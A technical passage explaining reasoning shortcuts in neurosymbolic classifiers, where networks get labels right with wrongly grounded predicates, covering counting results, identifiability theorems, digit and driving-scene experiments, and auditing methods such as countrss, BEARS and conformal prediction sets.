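| Both | Stop | Both | Both | Red light |

All three networks make the right decision in every row, because the rule treats pedestrians and red lights as interchangeable. They also have the same training loss, so more images labeled "stop" or "go" would not tell them apart.

The explanations do differ. When there is only a pedestrian, both faulty networks trace the decision to a red light that is not there.

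To define this precisely, let g be the true combination of predicates in a scene, α(g) the combination that the network reports, and β the function that derives the label from a combination by the rules. The remapping α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from g for at least one combination, but

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every g that occurs in the data. The network must also be capable of learning α. If the network reports different combinations for different images of the same kind of scene, α(g) is a probability distribution over combinations. A shortcut is deterministic if each kind of scene always leads to the same combination.

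### Counting the shortcuts

Suppose that every combination of predicates occurs in the training data and that the network can learn any remapping. If M combinations lead to the same label, the network can replace each of them with any of the M without changing the label. That gives M choices for each of M combinations, or Mᴹ in total. Multiplying over all labels y gives the formula that Marconato, Teso and Passerini derived:

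number of label-preserving maps = ∏ M_y^(M_y)

One of these maps is the correct one, and all the others are shortcuts. These are the results for three rules with two yes-or-no predicates, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of the two is true:

| Rule | Combinations per label | Label-preserving maps | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 2·C₁ + C₂ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = C₁ ∨ C₂ | 1, 3 | 1¹ × 3³ = 27 | 26 |
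| Y = C₁ ⊕ C₂ | 2, 2 | 2² × 2² = 16 | 15 |

With the first rule, the label can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value determines both predicates. The second rule has the same structure as the driving rule without the green light. When the green light is included, six combinations lead to "stop" and two to "go", so there are 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 label-preserving maps.

The number of maps grows very quickly with the size of the task. For the sum of two handwritten digits, the formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps. For a version of the BDD-OIA driving dataset with 21 predicates, Marconato and colleagues calculate a product with 904 digits.

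These counts are not probabilities, because training does not choose a map at random. Networks may learn a shortcut more often in a task that has only one than in a task that has a million. For the driving rule, however, we can bound the probability of success, because swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" changes neither the rule nor the loss. If the random initialization treats the two outputs alike, the network is exactly as likely to learn the swapped names as the correct ones, so it learns the correct ones at most half the time.

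### Data, architecture and training method

The number of label-preserving maps rises if some combinations are missing from the training data. If no training image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network can map that scene to any of the four combinations, so the count for the "or" rule rises from 27 to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. In nine of these maps, the network outputs false for both predicates when both are true, and the car drives on. The shortcut then causes a wrong decision, but only in a scene that the training data did not cover.

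Restricting the network reduces the number of shortcuts. For the exclusive-or rule, suppose the two bits come as separate images and one shared network classifies each image separately. The network can behave in only four ways: it can read the bits correctly, swap 0 and 1, always answer 0, or always answer 1. The two constant answers make every exclusive-or equal 0, which contradicts half the labels. Swapping 0 and 1 in both images leaves the exclusive-or unchanged, so the swap is the only one of the original 15 shortcuts that remains.

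The same restriction eliminates all 26 shortcuts for the "or" rule, because swapping would turn two 0s into two 1s and change the label. The restriction cannot help with the driving classifier, because pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same image. Both predicates depend on the same pixels, so either can learn to respond to either object.

Marconato and colleagues prove that DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks have the same deterministic shortcuts, so switching between these ways of building in the rules does not reduce their number. The three calculate differently when the network is uncertain, but once every predicate is certainly true or false, the same rule leads to the same label in all of them.

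### How training can entrench an error

In the example used earlier to compare training methods, the network gave red light a probability r = 0.9 and pedestrian p = 0.2, so the probability P of "stop" was 0.92. Suppose now that the image shows a pedestrian and no traffic light. The derivatives of P are the same as before:

∂P/∂r = 1 − p = 0.8  and  ∂P/∂p = 1 − r = 0.1

The wrong predicate has eight times the effect because the derivatives depend on the network's probabilities, not on what the image shows. The imbalance grows as the network becomes more confident. When r reaches 0.99, the derivative for pedestrian is 0.01.

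Strictly speaking, gradient descent changes the scores that the sigmoid function converts to probabilities, and the sigmoid is flatter near 0.9 than near 0.2. With this correction, the push on the red-light score is 4.5 times as strong as the push on the pedestrian score, and the direction is the same.

The loss does not push the network toward the correct predicates. Exchanging the two probabilities, so that pedestrian is 0.9 and red light 0.2, leaves the probability of "stop" at 0.92. On a direct path between these two states, the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.23 at the halfway point, where both predicates are at 0.55 and the probability of "stop" is about 0.80, before it falls again. Pedestrian could instead rise first and red light fall later. But once both are high, the loss is close to zero, and nothing about this image causes training to lower red light.

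Only images labeled "go" train the network to lower the predicates' values. These images train it not to predict a red light on an empty road. But no "go" image contains a pedestrian, so none of them trains the network to distinguish a pedestrian from a red light.

Abductive learning would entrench the error even faster, because it would use the network's best guess, a red light and no pedestrian, as the training target.

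The same mechanism can also produce the correct meaning. If the pedestrian predicate happens to start with a higher score than the alternatives on images of pedestrians, training strengthens it. The outcome depends on the starting point, and we cannot tell from the labels which one occurred.

### When correct labels guarantee correct predicates

Under certain conditions, a network that predicts the labels perfectly must also have the right predicates. Samuele Bortolotti and others proved this in 2025, and Marconato and colleagues restate the theorem with four assumptions:

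- The true predicates and the rules determine the labels, so the image contains no further information about the label.
- Each image has exactly one true combination of predicates.
- Each combination leads to exactly one label.
- The inference layer does not reward hedging. If two combinations lead to different labels, dividing the probability between them makes the most probable label less certain than it would be with the better of the two alone.

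If these assumptions hold and the task has no deterministic shortcuts, any classifier that maximizes the likelihood of the labels gives the true predicates for the images in the data. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss satisfy the last assumption, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators. Without that assumption, removing the deterministic shortcuts might not be enough, since a network could still reach the maximum by mixing several combinations.

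The hard condition to meet is the absence of deterministic shortcuts. According to the counting formula, an unrestricted network with complete data meets it only if each label corresponds to exactly one combination of predicate values. A task with three yes-or-no predicates would need eight different labels, and the driving task has two. With eight, each label would determine the value of every predicate, so collecting the labels would amount to annotating the predicates.

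The theorem is therefore most useful for restricted networks. If the same network reads each digit separately, pairs of identical digits are enough to identify every digit in the sum task. For example, two images of the same digit with a sum of 14 must both be 7s. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it does not show how wrong the predicates may be when the labels are 99% correct.

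### Learning from a limited number of examples

Wang and colleagues address this question in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (2023) for tasks in which the same network reads each of k separate inputs. In Marconato and colleagues' restatement, the main condition is that when all k inputs have the same value, different values must lead to different labels. The digit sum meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on are all different, but exclusive-or does not, because 0 ⊕ 0 and 1 ⊕ 1 are both 0.

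If the condition holds, the predicate error rate is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error rate as the latter approaches zero. For example, suppose that a network misreads a share e of all 3s as 8s. It misreads both digits in a pair of 3s with a probability of about e², which gives a sum of 16 instead of 6. A label error of this kind is much rarer than the misreadings that cause it. With two digits, a label error rate of 1% is therefore compatible with a predicate error rate of around 10%, depending on the task's constants.

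The number of examples needed to keep the predicate error at or below ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, where k is the number of inputs. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many examples with two inputs and sixteen times as many with four. If the condition fails, no such bound exists. In the exclusive-or task, for example, a network can get every predicate wrong by swapping 0 and 1 and still predict every label correctly.

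*Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) relates the risk of shortcuts in unrestricted networks to the complexity of the rules. Marconato and colleagues describe this complexity as the number of predicate combinations that a label rules out, averaged over the labels in the data. In the driving task, "stop" rules out two of the eight combinations and "go" rules out six, so the average is four if both labels are equally common. The maximum is seven, which requires every label to leave only one combination.

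Whenever the average is below the maximum, some network predicts every label correctly but has an infinite loss on the predicates. Because the loss is logarithmic, it becomes infinite if the network gives the true combination a probability of zero on even a tiny share of images. The theorem does not indicate how likely training is to produce such a network. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found that the risk of shortcuts fell as the rules became more complex, in both probabilistic systems and abductive learning.

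*A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (He and Li, 2025) objects that Wang and colleagues' condition often does not apply, because a row of identical values may not be a valid input. It starts instead with a network that already groups its inputs correctly, so that all images of a 3 get the same output and images of other digits get different ones. Pretraining can encourage such grouping. The remaining problem is to assign each group a value so that the values are consistent with all the training labels.

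If the puzzle has exactly one solution, the network can learn the predicates, and the number of examples it needs grows only with log(1/ε). This is far fewer than 1/εᵏ, but the grouping assumption means that most of the perception problem is already solved. If the puzzle has several solutions, no amount of data is enough to identify the correct one. Even with unlimited data, the expected error is then bounded only by d/L, where d is the number of groups on which the solutions disagree and L is the number of possible values.

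An ordinary constraint solver can search for the solutions before training. For the driving rule, a network that perfectly separates the four kinds of scene still has to assign predicate values to the three that require stopping. There are 3! = 6 ways to do this even if each kind of scene gets its own combination of values, so grouping the scenes correctly does not ensure that the predicates have the right meaning.

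### Experiments with digits

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks learn shortcuts in practice. They began with two tasks in which the training data included every combination. One was to find the parity of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the other was to add two handwritten digits. For each method, they trained networks until they had 30 with a likelihood of at least 0.95, then checked how many of these had learned a shortcut:

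| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, bits read together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit sum, digits read together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Either task, each input read separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Almost all unrestricted networks learned the wrong predicates, even with complete data and nearly perfect labels. Networks that read each input separately never did. For the exclusive-or of two bits, reading inputs separately still leaves one shortcut, which is to swap 0 and 1 in both bits. This shortcut doesn't work for three bits because swapping 0 and 1 in all of them changes the parity.

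The next experiments left out some combinations of digits. In one task, the training data contained only pairs of even digits and pairs of odd digits, with these sums:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

There are no pairs of identical digits here, so the argument that identified every digit no longer works. One alternative is to read 0, 1, 5 and 6 as "3", 2, 3, 7 and 8 as "5", and 4 and 9 as "7". All eight sums are still correct, but every digit except 4 and 9 shares a reading with digits that look nothing like it.

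Marconato and colleagues count seven possible readings for the even digits and seven for the odd ones, but solving the equations with digits from 0 to 9 gives only six for each. That still leaves 36 combinations, far from a unique solution. The solutions disagree on all ten digits, so He and Li's bound on the error is 10/10, which provides no guarantee.

A second task used only three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The networks had to predict either the sum or the product. They could get every sum right while reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. Because 2 appears only with 0, they could read the 2 as any digit and still get the product right.

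The table lists average F1 scores over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. All these networks read each digit separately:

| Task | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: predicates | Semantic loss: labels | Semantic loss: predicates | Logic Tensor Networks: labels | Logic Tensor Networks: predicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs, sum | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Three pairs, sum | 68.1 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 |
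| Three pairs, product | 100.0 | 37.6 | 100.0 | 76.1 | 98.1 | 78.1 |

The predicate scores near zero are worse than guessing, since random answers would be right about one time in ten. A network that simply couldn't recognize the digits would not score this low. These networks distinguished the digits well enough to get the sums right, but consistently labeled them wrongly. In the runs that Marconato and colleagues show for the even and odd pairs, DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three of the ten digits.

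The problem is milder for the products because most of the digits have fewer possible readings. The semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks reached predicate scores above 75 but never recognised a 2. An average over all the predicates can therefore be fairly high even when one predicate is always wrong.

Some of the label scores are also low. DeepProbLog scored 68.1, so it had not learned the three sums properly, and its wrong predicates may partly result from unsuccessful training. Unsuccessful training does not explain the wrong predicates under the semantic loss, which scored 99.5 on the labels and zero on the predicates.

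### Experiments with driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues then used BDD-OIA, with four actions and 21 predicates such as "red light", "person" and "road clear". They trained DeepProbLog on about 16,000 frames with and without the human annotations of the predicates. They also tested two classifiers that always used these annotations. One learned the predicates first and then applied the rules without further training. The other, CBM-AUC, is a concept bottleneck model that also finds additional predicates by itself. The F1 scores were:

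| Classifier | Actions | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| DeepProbLog, action and predicate labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Predicates learned first, then rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The classifier with the best score for actions had by far the worst predicates. A developer who compared the four classifiers only on their driving decisions would choose it. Developers commonly choose this way, and Marconato and colleagues selected their own training settings by the label scores.

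All the DeepProbLog versions received the same image features, from a detector already trained on street scenes. These features supported a predicate score of about 60 when annotations were available, so the low score without annotations is not due to a lack of visual information.

The result is less clear-cut than those for digits. The strict definition of a reasoning shortcut requires optimal labels, and 71.4 is well short of optimal. Some of the predicate errors are probably ordinary detection mistakes, which also affect the classifiers with annotations. The annotations are unreliable too, especially for left turns, where many frames lack predicates that the correct action requires. But the errors also followed a pattern typical of shortcuts. For some actions, the network output the same combination of predicates for every scene.

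### When a shortcut does no harm

Marconato and colleagues point out that a classifier with reasoning shortcuts can still be useful, since shortcuts need not reduce accuracy and do not affect validity. A pedestrian, for example, needs the car to stop, regardless of which predicate made it stop.

This is a good answer if people use only the label, the scenes resemble the training data, and the rules stay the same. For example, a program that sorts archived dashcam images into "stop" and "go" may need nothing more. Someone can measure its accuracy on fresh images from the same source, and the names of the predicates do not affect the result.

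The condition about familiar scenes is easy to overlook because validity does not depend on it. If the network misses a pedestrian in an unfamiliar scene, "go" is still a valid output.

The answer fails when people rely on the predicates themselves. They do this when they read the explanations, reuse the predicates for another task or edit the rules, for instance to let an ambulance pass a red light. Engineers also do it in formal verification, which tries to prove that a network has some property on all inputs. To prove that the car always stops for a pedestrian, they would have to state this using the pedestrian predicate. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, that predicate is never true. The statement "if Pedestrian, then Stop" is then true of every image, and engineers can prove it without establishing anything about pedestrians.

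## How an auditor can check what the predicates mean

Correct labels and obeyed rules are no evidence that the predicates have the right meanings, so an auditor needs other tests. Some use only the rules and the training data to check, before training, whether wrong meanings are possible. Others examine the trained network, usually with images in which people have marked the predicates.

### Counting the possible readings

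A task is ambiguous if more than one reading of the predicates gives every training example its correct label. The product formula of Marconato, Teso and Passerini counts these readings only when the data are complete and the network is unrestricted. Checking every possible reading becomes impractical even for small tasks, because three yes-or-no predicates allow 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) maps from true to reported combinations of values, and four allow 16¹⁶ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹).

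The benchmark suite rsbench, by Bortolotti and colleagues, includes a program for this purpose, countrss. It represents a reading as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each true predicate value and a column for each value the network might report. In the driving task, a 1 in the row "pedestrian" and the column "red light" means that the network reports pedestrians as red lights. The program turns the cells into variables of a propositional formula, which is true only if the table leads to the correct label for every combination in the training data. Each solution of the formula is a possible reading, so a standard solver can count the readings. For larger tasks, countrss uses an approximate counter, whose result is within a chosen margin of the true number with a chosen probability.

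Bortolotti and colleagues tried the program on three handwritten bits. With all eight combinations in the data, it found 6 readings when the label was the "and" of the bits and 24 when it was their exclusive-or. With a single training example, the exclusive-or had 192 readings. The "and" had 48 if the example was positive and 336 if it was negative.

A short calculation reproduces these figures. Each output reads a different bit, which allows 3! = 6 arrangements. Each output can copy its bit, invert it, always give 0 or always give 1, so there are 6 × 4³ = 384 possible readings without any data. Complete data for "and" force every output to copy its bit, which leaves 6 readings. Exclusive-or also allows any two outputs to invert their bits. Each arrangement then has 4 readings, one with no inversions and three with a pair inverted, for a total of 6 × 4 = 24. These totals include the correct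 reading, so a task without shortcuts has a count of 1.

The calculation assumes that each output depends on a single true bit. Marconato and colleagues explain that countrss needs this assumption because the formula would otherwise be far too large for current solvers. But a driving network takes in the whole image, and it may learn a red-light predicate that fires for both pedestrians and red lights. The rule Pedestrian ∨ Red has two readings under this assumption, the correct one and the one with swapped names, but 27 for an unrestricted network. A count above 1 is therefore a sound warning, but a count of 1 is reassuring only if the network processes each object separately.

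### Searching for a second reading

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know whether any wrong reading exists. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) presents a procedure for this that uses answer set programming, in which a programmer describes what counts as a solution and a solver finds everything that fits. The procedure first checks that the intended reading obeys the rules, then excludes it and looks for another. If the solver finds none, the intended reading is the only one. Takemura and colleagues prove that this answer is always right for one-to-one readings, in which no two kinds of image share a value.

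Their introductory example has four images, showing the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two rules: the values for the images of 0 and 3 must add up to 3, and so must the values for the images of 1 and 2. The image of 0 can take any of the four values, which determines the value of the image of 3. The other two images can then take the remaining two values in either order, so there are 4 × 2 = 8 one-to-one readings. If someone reveals that the image of 1 is a 1, the image of 2 must be a 2. This leaves 2 readings, which differ only in the order of 0 and 3, and a label for either of those images decides between them.

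The paper's introduction gives 4 remaining readings instead of 2. 4 is correct if images may share a value, because the images of 0 and 3 then still have all four options. A later example reveals the 0 instead of the 1 and correctly lists 2 readings.

Deciding whether the intended reading is the only one is coNP-complete. A wrong reading is easy to check against the rules once someone has found it, but no known method can always confirm quickly that there is none. Counting the wrong readings is #P-complete, like computing the exact probability of a formula. These are worst-case results. On eight rsbench tasks, the solver took about half a second or less, although it stopped after 10,000 readings.

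| Task | Wrong readings if values may repeat | One-to-one wrong readings |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| Selected sums of the digits 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of even or odd pairs | 35 | 1 |
| Two objects with matching attributes | 10,000 or more | 5,759 |
| BDD-OIA driving task | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The equations for the task with even and odd pairs have 36 solutions, of which one is the correct reading and 35 are wrong. Only one of the wrong readings is one-to-one, and it swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. But some networks trained on this task used only three of the ten digits, so counting only one-to-one readings leaves out the ones those networks learned.

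The column that allows repeated values is the safer guide, because ordinary training does not force a network to use every value. For the digits 0 to 4, the one-to-one count is zero, yet a network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 and still get every sum right. For the last two tasks, Takemura and colleagues used only a few made-up examples, so a full dataset could rule out some of the readings but not add any.

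Takemura and colleagues show that a simpler test, checking whether swapping any two values breaks a rule, can miss shortcuts. Suppose that three images must have consecutive values, with 0 following 2. The intended reading is 0, 1, 2, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also obey the rules. The task still passes the test because swapping any two values breaks a rule.

### Symmetries between wrong readings

A list of ten thousand wrong readings is more useful if an auditor can group those that amount to the same failure. One way is to look for symmetries, which are relabellings of the values that turn every solution of the rules into another solution. Takemura and colleagues define a symmetry as a single relabelling applied to all predicates at once, but Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that this does not fit predicates with different kinds of values, such as colours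 and shapes.

Xu's main example is the rsbench task with two objects, where the label is positive if they have the same colour, shape and material. With two colours, three shapes and two materials, 12 combinations fit a positive label, which makes 66 pairs of combinations. Applying a single relabelling to every attribute of both objects requires numbering each attribute's values and treating, say, colour 0 and shape 0 as the same value. Only one relabelling then works, apart from the one that changes nothing. It connects the 12 combinations in six pairs and leaves the other 60 pairs, or 90.91%, unexplained. If each attribute of each object can have its own relabelling, symmetries connect all 12 combinations and leave 0% of the pairs unexplained.

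The naive figure is hard to recognise as an error because it is stable. When Xu changed the order of the shapes in the configuration file, the figure stayed at 90.91%, but the relabelling swapped different shapes. An auditor can therefore list the values in another order and check whether the same ones still come out as interchangeable.

The correct 0% means that all 12 combinations are interchangeable, so a positive label does not show which one is present, and the rule may still be unsafe. Xu trained 20 models on this rule with deliberately noisy artificial inputs. In 30,000 test cases, the models made 20,223 predicate errors that still satisfied the rule.

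The corrected definition also misses the most familiar shortcut in the driving task, which is swapping "pedestrian" and "red light". The definition covers relabelling the values of each predicate, such as "yes" and "no", but not exchanging one predicate for another. Three combinations of pedestrian and red light fit "stop", and the only relabelling that preserves this set is the one that changes nothing. The swap therefore counts as unexplained, although it is a symmetry of the rule.

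### Do trained networks fail where the theory predicts?

To compare the theory with trained networks, Xu also trained ten networks on the sums of two handwritten digits and ten on the products, using random pairs of all the digits. Xu tested each network on 2,000 new pairs and counted the cases in which it misread a digit but still got the answer right. There were 94 such cases, all in the product task with an answer of 0. Across the two tasks, more than one pair of digits can produce 49 of the answers, and the corrected symmetry analysis had flagged only the product 0.

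A network that reads 0 and 3 as 0 and 7 still gets the product right, because any number times 0 is 0. When the product isn't 0, a network that misreads a digit gets it right only if a second error cancels the first. During training, once the network assigns a probability close to 1 to one digit being 0, the label provides almost no information about the other. When Xu renumbered the digits so that 7 played the role of 0, all 33 errors of this kind occurred at 7.

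Symmetry theory only partly explains this match. Xu simulated random misreadings at each network's own error rates, and 99.9% of those that left the answer intact also occurred when the answer was 0. The real networks made more of these misreadings, 9.4 per network instead of 6.2, but also at 0. Another version of the analysis, which uses the same relabelling for both digits because a single network reads both, flagged twelve more answers. None of them produced an error of this kind in 12,000 tests. Xu says a symmetry result identifies where failures could occur but doesn't predict that they will.

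The networks also classified about 97% of the pairs correctly, so these were isolated errors rather than predicates with the wrong meaning. The experiment is good evidence about where labels fail to reveal an error, and an auditor can use that information to decide which images to annotate first. It is much weaker evidence about which wrong meanings a network will learn.

### Comparing predicates with human annotations

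The most direct check on a trained network is to have people mark which predicates are true in each test image and compare their labels with the network's outputs. Suppose the test set has 100 scenes with only a red light, 100 with only a pedestrian and 100 with neither, and the red-light predicate fires on every scene in the first two groups. Its recall is 1, because it fires on every red-light scene. Its precision is 0.5, because half of the scenes it fires on have no red light, and its F1 score is 0.67.

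A poor detector that fires at random on many kinds of scene could also get that score. A confusion matrix, which tabulates the true values against the reported ones, distinguishes the two cases. Here it would show all 100 pedestrian scenes in the "red light" column, so the auditor would know that the predicate consistently detects something, and what it detects.

rsbench also measures collapse, the share of possible values that the network never uses. If a matrix has m possible values and p of them occur among the network's answers, collapse is 1 − p/m. A network that uses three of the ten digits scores 0.7.

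The driving task without the green light has four possible combinations. A network whose red-light predicate fires for everything reports only two of them, "none" and "red light", so its collapse is 0.5. A network that has swapped the names uses all four and scores 0, the same as a perfect one. Marconato and colleagues warn that collapse does not detect such swaps. The formula also counts a combination as used even if it occurs only once, so a few stray errors can hide a collapse.

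Bortolotti and colleagues measured F1 scores and collapse for several types of classifier on three tasks. In one, the classifier has to decide whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. Another, SDD-OIA, is a computer-generated version of the BDD-OIA driving task. During training, the concept bottleneck models also received the correct values of some predicates:

| Task | Classifier | Labels (F1) | Predicates (F1) | Collapse |
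|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs | DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Even or odd pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Even or odd pairs | Concept bottleneck | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.09 |
| Coloured shapes | DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Coloured shapes | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Coloured shapes | Concept bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| SDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
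| SDD-OIA | Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| SDD-OIA | Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The Logic Tensor Network for coloured shapes has a collapse of zero even though most of its predicates are wrong, so an auditor who checked only collapse would pass it.

An auditor without predicate annotations can test the classifier under a different rule, chosen so that the confused predicates lead to different decisions. For SDD-OIA, Bortolotti and colleagues changed the rule to let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency. The label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62 for DeepProbLog and from 0.82 to 0.72 for Logic Tensor Networks. The test needs only new labels, but an auditor cannot use it to tell wrong meanings from ordinary detection errors.

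### Disagreement between separately trained networks

Another check, which needs no annotations, is to train several networks from different random starting points until each predicts the labels well, then compare their predicates on the same images. If the task has no shortcuts and every network fits the data perfectly, the predicates must agree. Disagreement is therefore a sign of ambiguity, as long as the networks are accurate enough to rule out ordinary errors.

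Agreement among networks is weaker evidence. If each network in the driving task independently learns either the correct names or the swapped ones with equal probability, five networks will all agree about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵), and half of those agreements will be on the wrong names. Agreement on the wrong names is more likely if training favours one particular shortcut.

Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring the networks' disagreement by averaging their probabilities and computing the entropy of the average. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes-or-no predicate it ranges from 0 to 1 bit. If three of five networks give "pedestrian" a probability of 0.99 for some image and two give it 0.01, each network is almost certain, with an entropy of about 0.08 bits, but their average of 0.60 has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The auditor learns that the labels do not determine what this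 predicate means, but still has to look at images to find out which networks are right.

### Why a single network is confident in wrong predicates

Ideally, a single network's probabilities would reflect this uncertainty. If the labels don't distinguish pedestrians from red lights, the network should give both predicates a probability of about 0.5 when one of the two is present. But Marconato and colleagues report that classifiers of this kind tend to be very confident, even when their predicates are badly grounded.

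Part of the reason is that training rewards certainty about the label and doesn't penalize misplaced certainty about the predicates. The other part is that most predicate networks assume the predicates are independent given the image, which keeps the computation manageable. A network that represented the uncertainty accurately would give half of its probability to "pedestrian only" and half to "red light only". Under independence, giving each predicate a probability of 0.5 also gives 0.25 to "both" and 0.25 to "neither". Since "neither" means "go", the probability of "stop" falls to 0.75, and the loss is 0.29. A network that is certain of a red light has a loss near zero, whether or not there is one, so training pushes the network toward certainty even when it is unwarranted. With exclusive-or, the same uncertainty gives a higher loss of 0.69, because half of the probability goes to the wrong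 label.

According to Marconato and colleagues, Emile van Krieken and others proved in 2025 that the independence assumption prevents this kind of awareness for most sets of rules. There are two main ways around this limitation.

*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) replaces the predicate network with an ensemble. Each member still treats the predicates as independent, but one extra loss term rewards the members for learning different meanings, and another spreads their probabilities. Every member must still predict the labels, so the members can differ only on predicates that the labels do not determine. Their average is therefore uncertain about those predicates, here pedestrians and red lights, but remains confident about the others. Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 members are enough in practice, though this means training and running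 that many predicate networks. They also report that, for several kinds of classifier, BEARS's uncertainty estimates indicated shortcuts significantly better than those of other methods.

Neurosymbolic diffusion models, which van Krieken and others published in 2026, need only one network. The network starts with every predicate hidden and reveals them in steps, taking into account those already revealed. In the pedestrian scene, it might first draw "pedestrian" as true or false with equal probability. It can then give "red light" the opposite value. Either outcome leads to "stop", so uncertainty about the predicates no longer lowers the probability of the correct label. Marconato and colleagues write that these models match or beat BEARS both in how well their probabilities agree with their actual accuracy and in how accurate their predicates are on unfamiliar kinds of data.

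A user can identify which predicates to distrust with either method, but neither method corrects them. For example, a car that assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 still lacks a working pedestrian detector.

### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Many users find probabilities hard to interpret, so *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) introduces COCOCO, a method that gives them a set of plausible answers instead. COCOCO builds on conformal prediction, which guarantees that the set contains the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

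The guarantee comes from a calibration set, which consists of images with known answers that the network was not trained on. For each image, the program computes a score, which is one minus the probability that the network gave to the true answer. With 99 images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new image, the program scores each possible answer the same way and keeps those that do not exceed the threshold. The guarantee holds no matter how inaccurate the network is, as long as the new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

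COCOCO does this for the labels and the predicates, then removes inconsistent combinations. Suppose the label set contains only "stop", and the predicate sets allow a pedestrian or no pedestrian but rule out a red light. With neither a pedestrian nor a red light, the decision would be "go", so COCOCO drops that combination and only "pedestrian, no red light" remains. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that one round of such removals is enough. They report that, on eight datasets, COCOCO compared favourably with competing methods in performance and set size.

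For a badly grounded predicate, the result depends on how common the affected scenes are. For example, a red-light predicate might fire with a probability of 0.99 on every pedestrian. If the coverage target is 90% and 20% of the calibration images show a pedestrian and no red light, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the prediction set for nearly every image contains both "red light" and "no red light". These sets are useless for driving, but they reflect the predicate's unreliability and so alert the auditor.

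If only 5% of the images are like this, the threshold stays low. The method then reports "red light" as the only plausible answer for every pedestrian scene and still meets its target, because the guarantee is an average over all images. An auditor who cares about pedestrians should also check how often the sets contain the correct answer on pedestrian scenes alone.

Calibrating the predicates requires human annotations. COCOCO can use different images for each predicate, so nobody has to annotate a whole scene. However, guaranteeing many predicates jointly requires a stricter guarantee for each. For 20 predicates to be right together 95% of the time, the standard construction limits each one's error rate to 0.05/20 = 0.25%, which makes the sets larger. Bortolotti and colleagues offer another construction that avoids this problem.

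### Proofs about predicates

Engineers who formally verify a classifier state its properties in terms of predicates, such as "if the pedestrian predicate is above 0.5, the car stops". They do this because nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. A solver then tries to prove that no input breaks the property.

For the driving rule in DeepProbLog, this proof takes one line. If the pedestrian predicate has probability p and the red-light predicate r, the probability of "stop" is

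1 − (1 − p)(1 − r) = p + r(1 − p) ≥ p

so whenever p is above 0.5, "stop" is too. The proof is valid for every image and for every network, even one with random parameters that has never seen a street. It follows from the rule alone and therefore contains no information about what the predicate detects.

Other properties depend on the trained network. For instance, engineers might prove that small changes in brightness never switch the pedestrian predicate off. But if the meanings of the pedestrian and red-light predicates were swapped in training, the proof applies to the network's detection of red lights.

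Engineers have to combine the proof with a measurement to reach a conclusion about real pedestrians. If annotated images show that the predicate exceeds 0.5 in 98% of pedestrian scenes, the proof implies that the car stops in at least 98% of them. If the names were swapped, the predicate might never exceed 0.5 in scenes that contain only a pedestrian, and the proof would imply nothing about those scenes.

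Engineers can define "pedestrian" through a separate detector trained on human annotations instead of relying on the classifier's own predicate. The proof then concerns two networks and is no longer trivial, but it still does not cover pedestrians that the detector misses. Measuring the detector's miss rate again requires annotated images, and the number of images limits how precise the estimate can be. If the detector finds the pedestrian in all of 300 independent test scenes, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%.

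## Ways to tie predicates to their intended meanings

Whether a network can learn a shortcut depends on the rules, the scenes in the training data, the loss function and the network's architecture. In a 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues sort the known remedies by which of these factors each one changes.

### Annotating the predicates

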